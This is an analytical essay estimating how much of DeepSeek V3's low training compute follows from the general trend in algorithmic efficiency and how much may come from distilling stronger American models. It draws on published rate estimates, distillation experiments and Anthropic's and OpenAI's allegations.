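Amodei calls an improvement that halves the cost of a given result a "2x compute multiplier". He writes that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes finds ones of about 2, and very occasionally finds one of about 10. In 2020 his team estimated that algorithmic progress multiplied the value of compute by 1.68 a year. He guesses the figure is now about 4.

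He then applies this rate to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he says cost "a few $10M's" to train 9 to 12 months before the essay. If costs fall fourfold per year, an equally good model should cost 3 to 4 times less by January 2025. Amodei also thinks that matching Sonnet's quality would have taken about twice V3's compute. A model like V3 could therefore cost about 8 times less than Sonnet without any unusual skill. He concludes that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

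The cost of Sonnet is the weakest input, because Anthropic has never published an exact figure. Anthropic told a writer quoted in Willison (2025) that the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 1e26 FLOP model. That fits Amodei's figure, but both come from Anthropic. If "a few" means two to five, Sonnet cost $20 million to $50 million, or 3.6 to 9 times V3's $5.6 million. At V3's cost per FLOP, that would buy roughly 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP, which is within Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o.

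Amodei puts V3's training in November and December 2024, only 7 to 10 months after Sonnet's. If training costs fall fourfold a year, a model trained that much later would cost 2.2 to 3.2 times less, or 4.5 to 6.3 times less after Amodei's doubling to adjust for quality. Sonnet's possible costs, as multiples of V3's, fall on both sides of that range, so V3 could have been somewhat ahead of the trend or somewhat behind it.

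Whether V3 beat Amodei's trend depends on the factor of 2 for quality. Amodei bases that factor on Anthropic's internal tests and on outside ones, and stresses real-world coding. Benchmark scores give it less support. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which developed the method behind Epoch AI's capabilities index, puts the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and the October version at 1.97. V3's index score of 133.1 converts to about 1.91 on this scale, with GPT-4 and GPT-5 as fixed points. That makes V3 slightly better than the June version, the one that matches the training dates Amodei gave, and slightly worse than the October one. Without the factor of 2, V3 would beat the trend even if Sonnet had cost only $20 million.

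### From GPT-4 to V3

A longer comparison depends less on the exact month. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, but the usual outside estimate is about 2e25 FLOP. DeepSeek used about 3.3e24 for V3, which is 6 times less. Spread over 21 months, the yearly fall is

6^(12/21) ≈ 2.8

If the GPT-4 estimate is wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, the yearly figure could be anywhere from 1.9 to 4.2.

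The 2.8 is a lower bound, because V3 is better than the original GPT-4. A fair comparison would ask how much compute a laboratory would have needed to reach V3's level with GPT-4's methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its methods and data. The number k is how much the score rises with compute when methods stay the same. They estimate k at 0.168. V3's score is about 0.31 higher than GPT-4's, so matching it with GPT-4's methods would have taken

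e^(0.31/0.168) ≈ 6.3

times GPT-4's compute. Combined with the sixfold fall in compute, this makes V3 about 38 times as efficient as GPT-4, a gain of about 8 times a year.

This higher estimate is less certain than the lower bound. The estimates of k come from three families of Meta's models and range from 0.12 to 0.20, which puts V3's gain at about 28 to 80 times. The formula also uses one number for all capability, although V3 is stronger in mathematics than in factual recall.

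### How researchers estimated the yearly rate

V3's gain is hard to interpret without a typical rate of improvement to compare it with, and published rates range from about 3x to about 60x per year.

The lowest of these comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 on standard collections of text, mainly Wikipedia articles and newspaper prose. They started from a known formula in which a model's prediction error falls as its number of parameters N and its amount of training text D increase:

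error = A/N^α + B/D^β

They then multiplied N and D by factors that grow by a fixed percentage each year, and fitted those growth rates to the data. The compute needed for a given error halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year, which people usually round to 3.

This rate covers only text prediction in pre-training, so it leaves out later improvements such as reasoning training. The method also assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date. This is clearly false, and it is a serious problem here because the question is whether DeepSeek's software was better than average. Epoch AI reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be up to 9 times slower than the estimate, or faster.

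In their 2025 paper, Ho, Denain and colleagues used benchmark scores instead. With k fixed at 0.168, they calculated b for each model and found that b rose by about 0.297 a year among the best models. Dividing by k gives

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

times a year. The range is 1 to 50, mostly because of k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a rate of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20. They left out models they knew to be distilled, but including them changed the estimate only slightly, to about 5. As a check, they also looked directly for later models that reached the same scores with less compute. The median was a tenfold fall per year, but single results ran from 2 to 400.

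*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses that direct method. Its author, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), chose 13 score levels on the Artificial Analysis index. For each level, he found the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before, then fitted a line to their compute. The median fall is 16-fold per year. The average is 57-fold when weighted toward the levels he trusts more, and he rounds this to 60. His overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

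The weighted average of 57 depends heavily on one level, where the line falls 30,000-fold a year. That line begins with Grok 3, a very large model from Elon Musk's xAI. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with an estimated tenth of the compute. Scher acknowledges that methods did not improve tenfold in that week. Without this level, the weighted average would drop to about 25, while the median would barely change.

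Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper with Ho and Denain, objected that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. He withdrew the objection after Scher removed both models and got an average of 44 and the same median of 16. Shah still thinks the method overestimates the rate, because later developers have had more chances to tune their models to the benchmarks, but he agrees that 3 is too low for catch-up progress.

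Epoch AI surveyed these estimates, and its best guess is that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, including post-training, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold. It also points out that at 10-fold a year, V3 would have to be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. That is a reason to doubt such a high rate, because the two designs are fairly similar.

Several sources agree on 3 to 4 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the 8-month halving time next to Amodei's 4 times a year and a third estimate of about 3. However, these are not three measurements of the same thing, because the first covers text prediction, the second is an executive's guess, and the third comes from the falling prices of open models.

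### Why catching up can be faster than leading

The estimates above mix catch-up progress with efficiency progress at the frontier, and catch-up can be the faster of the two for several reasons.

The first model to reach a performance level is often inefficient. A company that wants to be first will train a very large model with whatever methods it has, and a later company can aim for the same score with a smaller one. The first model at a given level in Scher's data can therefore be unusually expensive, as Grok 3 was.

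Later companies can also build on methods others have published. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, which found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A company that adopts a proven method can skip most of those experiments, which lowers its R&D compute but not the cost of its final run. A later company can also train on answers from the model it is trying to match.

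Tuning to benchmarks and reasoning at length before answering also raise the measured rate without making training more efficient. Reasoning can raise a model's score without more pre-training, but the customer pays for the extra computing with every question.

The gains between two Alibaba models are partly real and partly apparent. Scher compared Qwen2.5 72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model released about 7.5 months later. The newer model took about one-eleventh of the training compute (7.8e23 FLOP against 8.6e24) and scored higher, but it wrote about seven times as much text to complete the tests. Before post-training, the two models were very close in ability. Because Alibaba made both, a difference in skill between companies can't explain the gain.

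Frontier progress could in principle be the faster of the two. If extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains at the frontier, a better method could improve a model as much as a very large increase in compute would.

### What is left for DeepSeek

If compute needs fall r-fold each year, the expected gain over the 21 months between the releases of GPT-4 and V3 is r^(21/12). Dividing V3's 38-fold gain by this number gives the part that the later date does not explain. The last column gives this part as a share of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, so a 4-fold gain counts as half of a 16-fold one.

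| Yearly rate | Origin of the rate | Expected gain in 21 months | V3's gain ÷ expected gain | Share left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | prediction of text, 2012 to 2023 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 47% |
| 4 | Amodei's guess | 11 | 3.4 | 33% |
| 6 | benchmark scores and k | 23 | 1.7 | 14% |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 56 | 0.7 | none |
| 16 | Scher's median | 128 | 0.3 | none |
| 57 | Scher's weighted average | about 1,200 | 0.03 | none |

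If efficiency improves threefold a year, the trend leaves almost half of V3's gain unexplained. If it improves tenfold or more, the trend accounts for the whole gain, and DeepSeek looks less efficient than the trend would predict. If V3 were only as good as GPT-4, the sixfold fall in compute would be in line with the trend even at the lowest rate.

The estimates of V3's gain (38-fold) and the yearly rate (sixfold) both rise as k falls. With the highest k, 0.20, the gain is 28-fold and the yearly rate is fourfold, which leaves a factor of 2.5 after accounting for V3's later arrival. With the lowest, 0.12, the gain is 80-fold and the rate is 20-fold, which leaves a factor of 0.4.

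The rate of 57 is not believable for this comparison, because it would make V3 about 30 times less efficient than a typical model at its level. Scher's line at a score of 20 is the most relevant, since GPT-4 scored 21.5, and it falls by a factor of 8.6 a year, close to V3's 8. Rates between 4 and 10 seem the most plausible for the period, and they leave a factor of 0.7 to 3.4 attributable to DeepSeek. Arriving later then explains at least two thirds of V3's gain over GPT-4, and possibly all of it. Any remaining gain may be partly due to help from stronger models' outputs.

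The same rates explain much less of the gap with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released only five months before V3. Llama used 11.5 times as much compute as V3, while the expected saving over five months is 1.8 times at a yearly rate of 4 and 2.6 times at 10. But Llama was far below the trend. It came out 16 months after GPT-4, used almost twice as much compute and scored only slightly higher, so by the same formula its methods were only about 1.2 times as efficient. Much of the elevenfold gap therefore comes from Llama's small efficiency gain over GPT-4.

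The trend also explains little about R1, which came out between one and four months after the OpenAI models it matched. Even if costs fall tenfold a year, a four-month delay reduces them by a factor of only 2.2. Amodei's explanation is that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that every company was spending very little on it, and raising that spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. Any company with a strong base model could therefore make a good reasoning model cheaply for a while, though he expected this to end as companies spent more.

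### Is the trend made of models like V3?

A good objection is that V3 may have helped set the trend it is being compared with. Trends in compute needs are estimated from models that needed little compute for their ability, and DeepSeek made some of the best-known ones. If the estimate includes V3, finding that V3 is on the trend proves very little.

This problem affects Scher's data. His lines at scores of 35 and 40 both start on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. The line at 30 starts on 24 December 2024, two days before V3's release date, and its first model is probably V3. OpenAI's o1 had reached some of these scores earlier, but it is missing because nobody has a good estimate of its compute. These three lines therefore measure how quickly other models reached the same scores with less compute than DeepSeek's models. They do not measure how much less compute V3 used than the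 models before it, yet they count toward the median of 16.

Some of the evidence does not depend on DeepSeek. The data behind the rate of 3 end in 2023, before V3 came out. The line at GPT-4's level is based on eight models. When Scher left out each one in turn, the yearly rate stayed between about 8 and 33, so removing V3, if it is one of the eight, would not lower the rate much. Epoch AI also compares two OpenAI models that used the same amount of compute, GPT-3 and the much later gpt-oss-20b. The later model does far better on MMLU, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year, but OpenAI may have distilled it from a larger model. Alibaba's elevenfold saving is weaker evidence on this point, because Qwen3 came out after DeepSeek had published V3's methods.

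Older evidence also suggests that progress does not come at a steady yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and most of the rest to a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. Both changes were public before GPT-4 came out. If progress mostly comes in such rare steps, the rate of 3 times a year measured up to 2023 could be too high for the architecture improvements of 2023 and 2024, and more of V3's gain would have to come from data or from DeepSeek's own engineering.

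Scher draws his trend lines through the cheapest model at each level, so only the most efficient developers are on them, even where the trend is independent of V3. Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek and published its large model in the same year, yet that model was far from the trend. Shah, who is sceptical of the highest rates, still expects DeepSeek's models to be more efficient than most. Arriving later made V3's low compute possible, but a typical laboratory starting on the same day would probably have needed more.

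## How much came from the outputs of stronger models?

V3's later date explains most or all of its efficiency gain over GPT-4. If DeepSeek trained partly on the outputs of American models, some of any remaining gain is owed to the companies that built them. DeepSeek has denied part of this, its main accusers compete with it, and it has not published its training data. Experiments on other models give a better idea of how much training on a stronger model's outputs can improve a model.

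### Ways of learning from another model

In distillation, the model that supplies the outputs is the teacher and the one that trains on them is the student. The original method uses the teacher's probabilities. At every position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 6%, while ordinary training text shows only that the next word was Canberra. The developer trains the student to reduce

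loss = Σ T(x) × log(T(x) / S(x))

where T(x) and S(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token x, and the sum runs over all tokens. The loss is zero when the two models agree exactly. Each position teaches the student more than a single word would, but the developer needs the teacher's probabilities. Companies that sell access to closed models reveal few of them or none, so in practice a laboratory can use this method only on its own models and on open-weight ones.

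DeepSeek used a version of it for V4. *DeepSeek-V4* describes first training separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agentic tasks, then merging their skills into one student model. The student writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities toward the expert's. The loss is the formula above with T and S swapped. Because the student writes the text, training corrects the mistakes it makes. DeepSeek built all of the expert models itself.

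To distill a competitor's model, a developer usually sends this teacher model many questions, collects the answers and fine-tunes the student model to predict them like any other text. The answers may include the teacher's step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace.

A developer can also have the teacher grade several of the student's answers and use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. For R1, DeepSeek had V3 judge pairs of answers four times each, kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and trained a reward model on them, which then scored R1's answers for helpfulness. This kind of help is especially hard to detect afterwards because the grader's words never enter the student's training text.

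Finally, a laboratory can train on another model's outputs without meaning to, because people post chatbot answers on web pages and the software that collects training text copies them.

### What a thousand traces can do

In 2023, fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's answers seemed unlikely to close the gap between them. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. The models picked up ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. Human raters found their output competitive with ChatGPT's, but on automatic tests they closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks that the training examples covered heavily.

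Two years later, reasoning traces gave very different results. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller Qwen and Llama models, using about 800,000 samples averaging 5,355 tokens. In a separate project, s1, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) used only 1,000 questions, with traces from a Google Gemini model. Both projects built a student on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, which DeepSeek also trained separately with reinforcement learning alone. The table shows the percentage of questions each version answered correctly.

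| Version of Qwen2.5 32B | Teacher's traces | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's own chat model | none known | 26.7 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek's, with reinforcement learning only | none | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 59.6 |
| Distilled from R1 | about 800,000 | 72.6 | 62.1 |

The s1 training took about 7 GPU-hours and more than doubled the mathematics score. Part of that gain came from making the model continue reasoning at test time when it would have stopped. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the gap between s1 and the model trained without a teacher is about three questions. The gain from R1's traces is much larger than that. Even the smallest student in DeepSeek's set, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 on AIME, slightly above Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter chat model.

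*Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* reports a similar result from fewer than 920 examples, which made a model better than both its base version and versions trained only with reinforcement learning. The distilled model used logical connectives and human-sounding phrases much more often. Like the 2023 students, it had in a sense copied a style, but this style included checking its work and trying another approach, which leads to more right answers in a way that a confident tone does not. The base models of 2025 had also seen far more mathematics and code in pre-training, so a few examples may have been enough to bring out skills they already had.

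This would explain why the results from the two periods differ. A student model can learn a procedure from a thousand examples if it already knows most of the steps, but it can't learn a million facts that way, which fits V3's and V4 Pro's weakness at factual recall.

### Does a stronger teacher make a better student?

If the students gained mainly from the outputs of frontier models, replacing a strong teacher with a weak one should remove most of the gain. Researchers tried this in several 2026 studies, and the results vary with the task.

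*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to write summaries, and found that nearly all the benefit depended on the teacher. One teacher, a reasoning model, scored 88.6 on a checklist of summary quality. Its student scored 75.1, which was 18.7 points above the untrained model. Another teacher, a model of the same size that does not reason at length, scored 68.8. Its student scored 56.9, which was 0.6 points above the untrained model and within the margin of error.

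The opposite happened in *Beyond the Answer* (2026), where the teacher repaired and rewrote reasoning traces for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before training, the Qwen model answered 34.2% of questions correctly on MuSiQue, a test whose questions require several steps of reasoning. After training, it scored between 57.8% and 59.3%, whichever teacher rewrote the traces. The best score came when the teacher was the same model as the untrained student. The choice of teacher mattered more on a related test that the student had not trained for, where scores ranged from 62.0% to 68.6%.

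A broader set of teacher-student pairings gave similar results. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than one with 32 billion. Traces from R1 did little to improve a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and teachers from an unrelated model family tended to do worse. The study found no simple rule for predicting a good match. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) looks for a rule that applies to individual traces. It gives the student the first part of a correct solution and counts how often the student can finish it.

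The style of a reasoning trace can matter more than which model solved the problem. *TraceForge* (2026) trained student models on identical answers from an OpenAI model, paired with reasoning from two different sources. The student solved 59% of the problems in HumanEval+, a programming test, when the reasoning was in the style of its own model family, but 4% with the other reasoning, probably because that training damaged the model. The familiar style had a smaller advantage, 3.7 points, over the teacher's own traces. *TraceForge* still concludes that a capable teacher is "necessary but not sufficient".

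Withholding the teacher's reasoning reduces the benefit to the student but doesn't eliminate it. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), students learned to carry out tasks on websites. They succeeded 41.5% of the time after training on full traces of reasoning and actions, and 33.6% after training on the actions alone. Cutting off each piece of reasoning at 250 characters was worse than removing it, with a success rate of 26.8%. When the teacher was allowed to think for longer, its student's success rate fell to 24.4%. The researchers suspect that more of the teacher's thinking was then hidden, with only a summary shown.

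These students are all far smaller than V3, which has 671 billion parameters. A large student's abilities are closer to a strong teacher's, so it should cope better with the teacher's traces, but it also has less to gain from them.

### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

Suspicion about DeepSeek predates R1. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's API, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. When R1 came out, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models, and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation.

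During the peer review of its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the denial was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, said he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the training method suggest it works well enough without OpenAI's examples.

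The paper's results support the denial. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, and R1-Zero had already achieved about 97% of R1's gain over the base model through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek did use example answers to train R1, but they started as R1-Zero's reasoning, which human annotators and V3 rewrote to make it more readable.

However, the denial covers only reasoning examples. R1 also trained on other material, such as general questions and answers from V3's post-training set. In its statement to the referees, DeepSeek did not say who or what wrote those.

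DeepSeek acknowledges that V3 may also have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, V3's pre-training text came only from web pages and e-books, with no deliberate synthetic data. But some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". DeepSeek says it did not intentionally include such answers in the cooldown, the last phase of pre-training, but does not say how many the pages contained.

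These web pages may have mattered for R1 as well as for V3. DeepSeek says that V3's pre-training text contained many reasoning traces, and that these let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of those traces may have come from chatbots. But any laboratory that collected web text in 2024, including Meta and OpenAI itself, would have picked up similar pages. This help is therefore mostly part of the compute savings from training a model later, and does little to explain why DeepSeek needed less compute than others at the same date.

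In a February 2026 memo to the US House committee on China, OpenAI returned to the subject and described DeepSeek's progress as part of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). DeepSeek had not commented publicly on the memo by the time of Liu's report. According to Liu, the allegations concern the past year, which would put most of the conduct after the release of V3 and R1. They are therefore better evidence about DeepSeek's later models than about those two.

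### What Anthropic alleges

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) gave the first detailed numbers. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs in violation of Anthropic's terms of service, and counted over 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000, which is less than 1% of the total.

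MiniMax's alleged requests concentrated on coding and tool use, while Moonshot's also covered data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek's allegedly included reasoning tasks, grading answers against a set of criteria, and rewriting answers to politically sensitive questions to pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's requests before MiniMax released the model it was training. It also says that MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If so, MiniMax believed a stronger teacher was worth having, whatever the experiments on small models suggest.

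Anthropic competes with all three companies and has long supported export controls on chips. In its post, it uses the allegations to defend those controls, arguing that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Outsiders cannot check the counts, because only Anthropic can see the requests. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reports that sceptics online pointed out that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded. That is a fair complaint about hypocrisy, but it does not affect whether the counts are right. CNN asked the three accused companies for comment, and its article included no reply from any of them.

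The allegations grew during the year. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In September it published a wider report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the report's counts as over 151 million exchanges for Alibaba and 23 million for Moonshot between May and July, over 3.4 million for Z.ai in June and July, and 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April, so the July exchanges can't have contributed to it.

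Two days before that report, the FBI and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of systematically mining American frontier models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The agencies don't compete with these companies, but they may have relied partly on information from the American laboratories.

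Moonshot did reply publicly once, about its Kimi K3 model. In July, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, answered that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) includes his reply, along with objections from researchers that the government had offered no evidence.

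Xian's point rules out Fable 5 as a source for K3's pre-training, because pre-training a model like this takes many weeks (V3's took about 55 days). It is weaker evidence against the use of Fable 5 in fine-tuning, which can take hours. It also leaves open whether Moonshot used earlier Claude models.

### How large the numbers are

The table converts the number of exchanges into tokens and compares each total with the 14.8 trillion tokens of text used to pre-train V3. It assumes that every exchange produced 5,355 tokens, the average length of the samples DeepSeek used to distil R1, and that the laboratory trained on all of that text.

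| Data | Exchanges or samples | Tokens | Share of V3's pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | 5 million | 0.00004% |
| DeepSeek, alleged in February | 150,000 | 0.8 billion | 0.005% |
| R1's traces for smaller models | 800,000 | 4.3 billion | 0.03% |
| Moonshot, alleged in February | 3.4 million | 18 billion | 0.12% |
| DeepSeek, alleged for July | 12.1 million | 65 billion | 0.44% |
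| MiniMax, alleged in February | 13 million | 70 billion | 0.47% |
| Moonshot, alleged for May to July | 23 million | 123 billion | 0.83% |
| Alibaba, alleged for May to July | 151 million | 809 billion | 5.5% |

The true token counts could easily be several times higher or lower. Coding agents make many short requests, and a lab may throw away most of what it collects. Each share would be less than half as large if measured against the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used for V4 Pro.

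The share of training tokens that came from stronger models is a poor guide to how much they mattered. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges come to about one token for every 18,000 in V3's pre-training text, but that doesn't mean they had little effect. The s1 project, at the top of the table, used by far the least text and more than doubled its student's score on AIME. V3's whole post-training took 5,000 of its 2.8 million GPU-hours, and it turned a program that continues text into one that answers questions.

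One reason is that examples from a teacher can make reinforcement learning work where it would otherwise fail, since a model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong. If a few thousand traces raised the chance of a right answer from 0.1% to 15.6%, R1-Zero's starting score on AIME, the same chip time would give the model almost 60 times as many questions it could learn from. Those traces would be too little text to notice in the total. The effect would be smaller for a model that already solves many of the problems, as V3 did in mathematics.

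The token count is even less informative if the exchanges were used for grading. If DeepSeek had used all 150,000 exchanges to have Claude compare pairs of answers, with four comparisons per pair, Claude could have judged 37,500 pairs. That is more than half the number DeepSeek used to train R1's helpfulness reward model. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of answers without any more exchanges with Claude.

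The 151 million alleged exchanges would also not necessarily help a thousand times as much as 150,000, because after the first few thousand good examples, more of the same kind add less. DeepSeek trained its student on 800,000 traces, 800 times as many as s1 used, and the student scored 16 points higher on AIME than s1, although the two projects also used different teachers.

The web pages in V3's training data may contain more chatbot output than most of the alleged campaigns collected. DeepSeek doesn't say how much of V3's pre-training text was chatbot answers, but if the share were only 0.1%, for illustration, that would be about 15 billion tokens, or 18 times the amount in the February allegation against DeepSeek. These would be ordinary answers scattered through the text, probably much less useful per token than selected reasoning traces.

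### The limit a teacher sets

A student that only imitates usually ends up below its teacher. None of the six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 matched R1's 79.8% on AIME, and the summary-writing student scored 75.1 against its teacher's 88.6. If the Chinese laboratories relied mainly on imitation, they could follow the frontier closely but not pass it, which would fit their lags of several months. But a laboratory that made its own discoveries with fewer chips could lag by the same amount, so the lags do not show which explanation is right.

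The limit is also less firm when reinforcement learning follows imitation, because the reward then comes from checking answers and not from resembling the teacher. R1's development gives an example in which DeepSeek's own R1-Zero played the teacher:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics competition) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, the teacher | 77.9 | 88.1 |
| After training on its rewritten traces | 59.0 | 58.0 |
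| After the first round of reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 |
| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 |

After training only to imitate its teacher, the student scored almost 20 points lower than the teacher on AIME. Further training raised its AIME score slightly above the teacher's, but it stayed behind on CNMO. DeepSeek attributes the early drop to the small number of examples.

A laboratory could follow the same path with a competitor's model, using it to get started and then improving with its own compute. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories use American models this way. It calls frontier data an excellent way to start a model reasoning but "far from being the primary driver" of the laboratories' progress, and expects that losing access to American models would do them little harm. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*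 argues instead that distillation has been essential to the rise of Chinese models. It relies on Chinese papers that describe the practice, which are good evidence that distillation is common but not that it accounts for most of the progress.

### A rough estimate

For V3, the remainder from the comparison with GPT-4 is an upper limit on how much stronger models' outputs contributed. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, that remainder is a factor of 3.4, or a third of V3's gain on a logarithmic scale. It also includes DeepSeek's own engineering, so the share due to stronger models' outputs should be smaller. An even split would give each a factor of about 1.8, or a sixth of the gain. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, there is no remainder.

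The yearly trend may already include some gains from distillation, which would hide part of the effect. The correction is probably small, since Ho, Denain and colleagues found nearly the same rate with and without the models they knew to be distilled.

The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B also suggests that stronger models' outputs contributed little. V3 already matched Llama before post-training, with an eleventh of the compute, so answers collected for post-training could not have caused that. Only chatbot text in the pre-training data could have, but Meta also used data from the web. Stronger models' outputs therefore probably saved DeepSeek less than a factor of 2 on V3. They were probably not necessary for R1's mathematics, if DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero is accurate.

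No similar limit exists for the models of 2026. The alleged exchanges are far more numerous and concentrate on coding and long tasks with tools, where results are often harder for a program to check than mathematics answers. A strong teacher or grader should help more in those areas than it helped R1. Just Security, which argues for sanctions against the accused companies, concedes that the benefit of a distillation campaign is "difficult to measure from the outside".

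### What would settle it

The accused laboratories could settle the question cheaply by post-training the same base model twice, once with the teacher's outputs and once without, and comparing the scores. At V3's reported cost, each extra run would take about $10,000 of chip time. Removing chatbot text from pre-training would mean repeating the $5.3 million run, though researchers could try it on small models first. No accused company has published such a test on a frontier-sized model.

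Outsiders can look for traces of a stronger model's outputs in a finished model. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues) proposes measuring how often a model is confused about its own identity, for example by claiming to be another company's product, and how closely its answers resemble those of other models. These signs can show that a model was trained on another model's text, but they do not easily distinguish deliberate fine-tuning from chatbot answers picked up from the web, and they do not measure how much capability the model gained from that text.

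No group of companies clearly avoids distillation, so it is hard to compare companies that distil with companies that don't. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* suggested a possible comparison group. It argued that independent laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distil because they lack good data, while laboratories inside large technology companies need distillation much less because they have data from their other products. Anthropic had not accused any of the large companies at that time, but it has since attributed by far its highest count to one of them, Alibaba.

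The remaining way to estimate how much the accused laboratories gained from American models is to see how much the lag grows if American companies shut them out. But in the forecast Tom's Hardware reported, Chinese companies lose access to rented chips abroad at about the same time as American models become harder to distil, so either change could explain a longer lag.

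## Do other laboratories with little compute show the same pattern?

V3 came close to the frontier on about 3.3e24 FLOP, but one result could be due to luck or an unusually good team. If a small amount of compute regularly produces near-frontier models, other laboratories should have produced them too.

In the table, compute is 6 × active parameters × pre-training tokens, as for V3, wherever the developer gave both numbers. This excludes post-training and experiments. A dash marks a missing figure.

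| Model (developer) | Date | Active parameters × tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost claim and what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (DeepSeek) | Dec 2024 | 37B × 14.8T | 3.3e24 | $5.6M, from DeepSeek, for the final run |
| MiniMax-M1 (MiniMax) | Jun 2025 | 45.9B × 7.5T, added to an older model | 2.1e24, plus the older model | $534,700, from MiniMax, for reinforcement learning only |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | Jul 2025 | 32B × 15.5T | 3.0e24 | — |
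| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Nov 2025 | built on Kimi K2 | 3.0e24, plus more post-training | $4.6M, from an unnamed press source, coverage unclear |
| Olmo 3 32B (Allen Institute for AI) | Nov 2025 | 32B × about 6T | about 1.1e24 | $2.75M, from the institute, for pre-training and post-training |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | Feb 2026 | 40B × 28.5T | 6.8e24 | — |
| V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | Apr 2026 | 13B × 32T | 2.5e24 | — |
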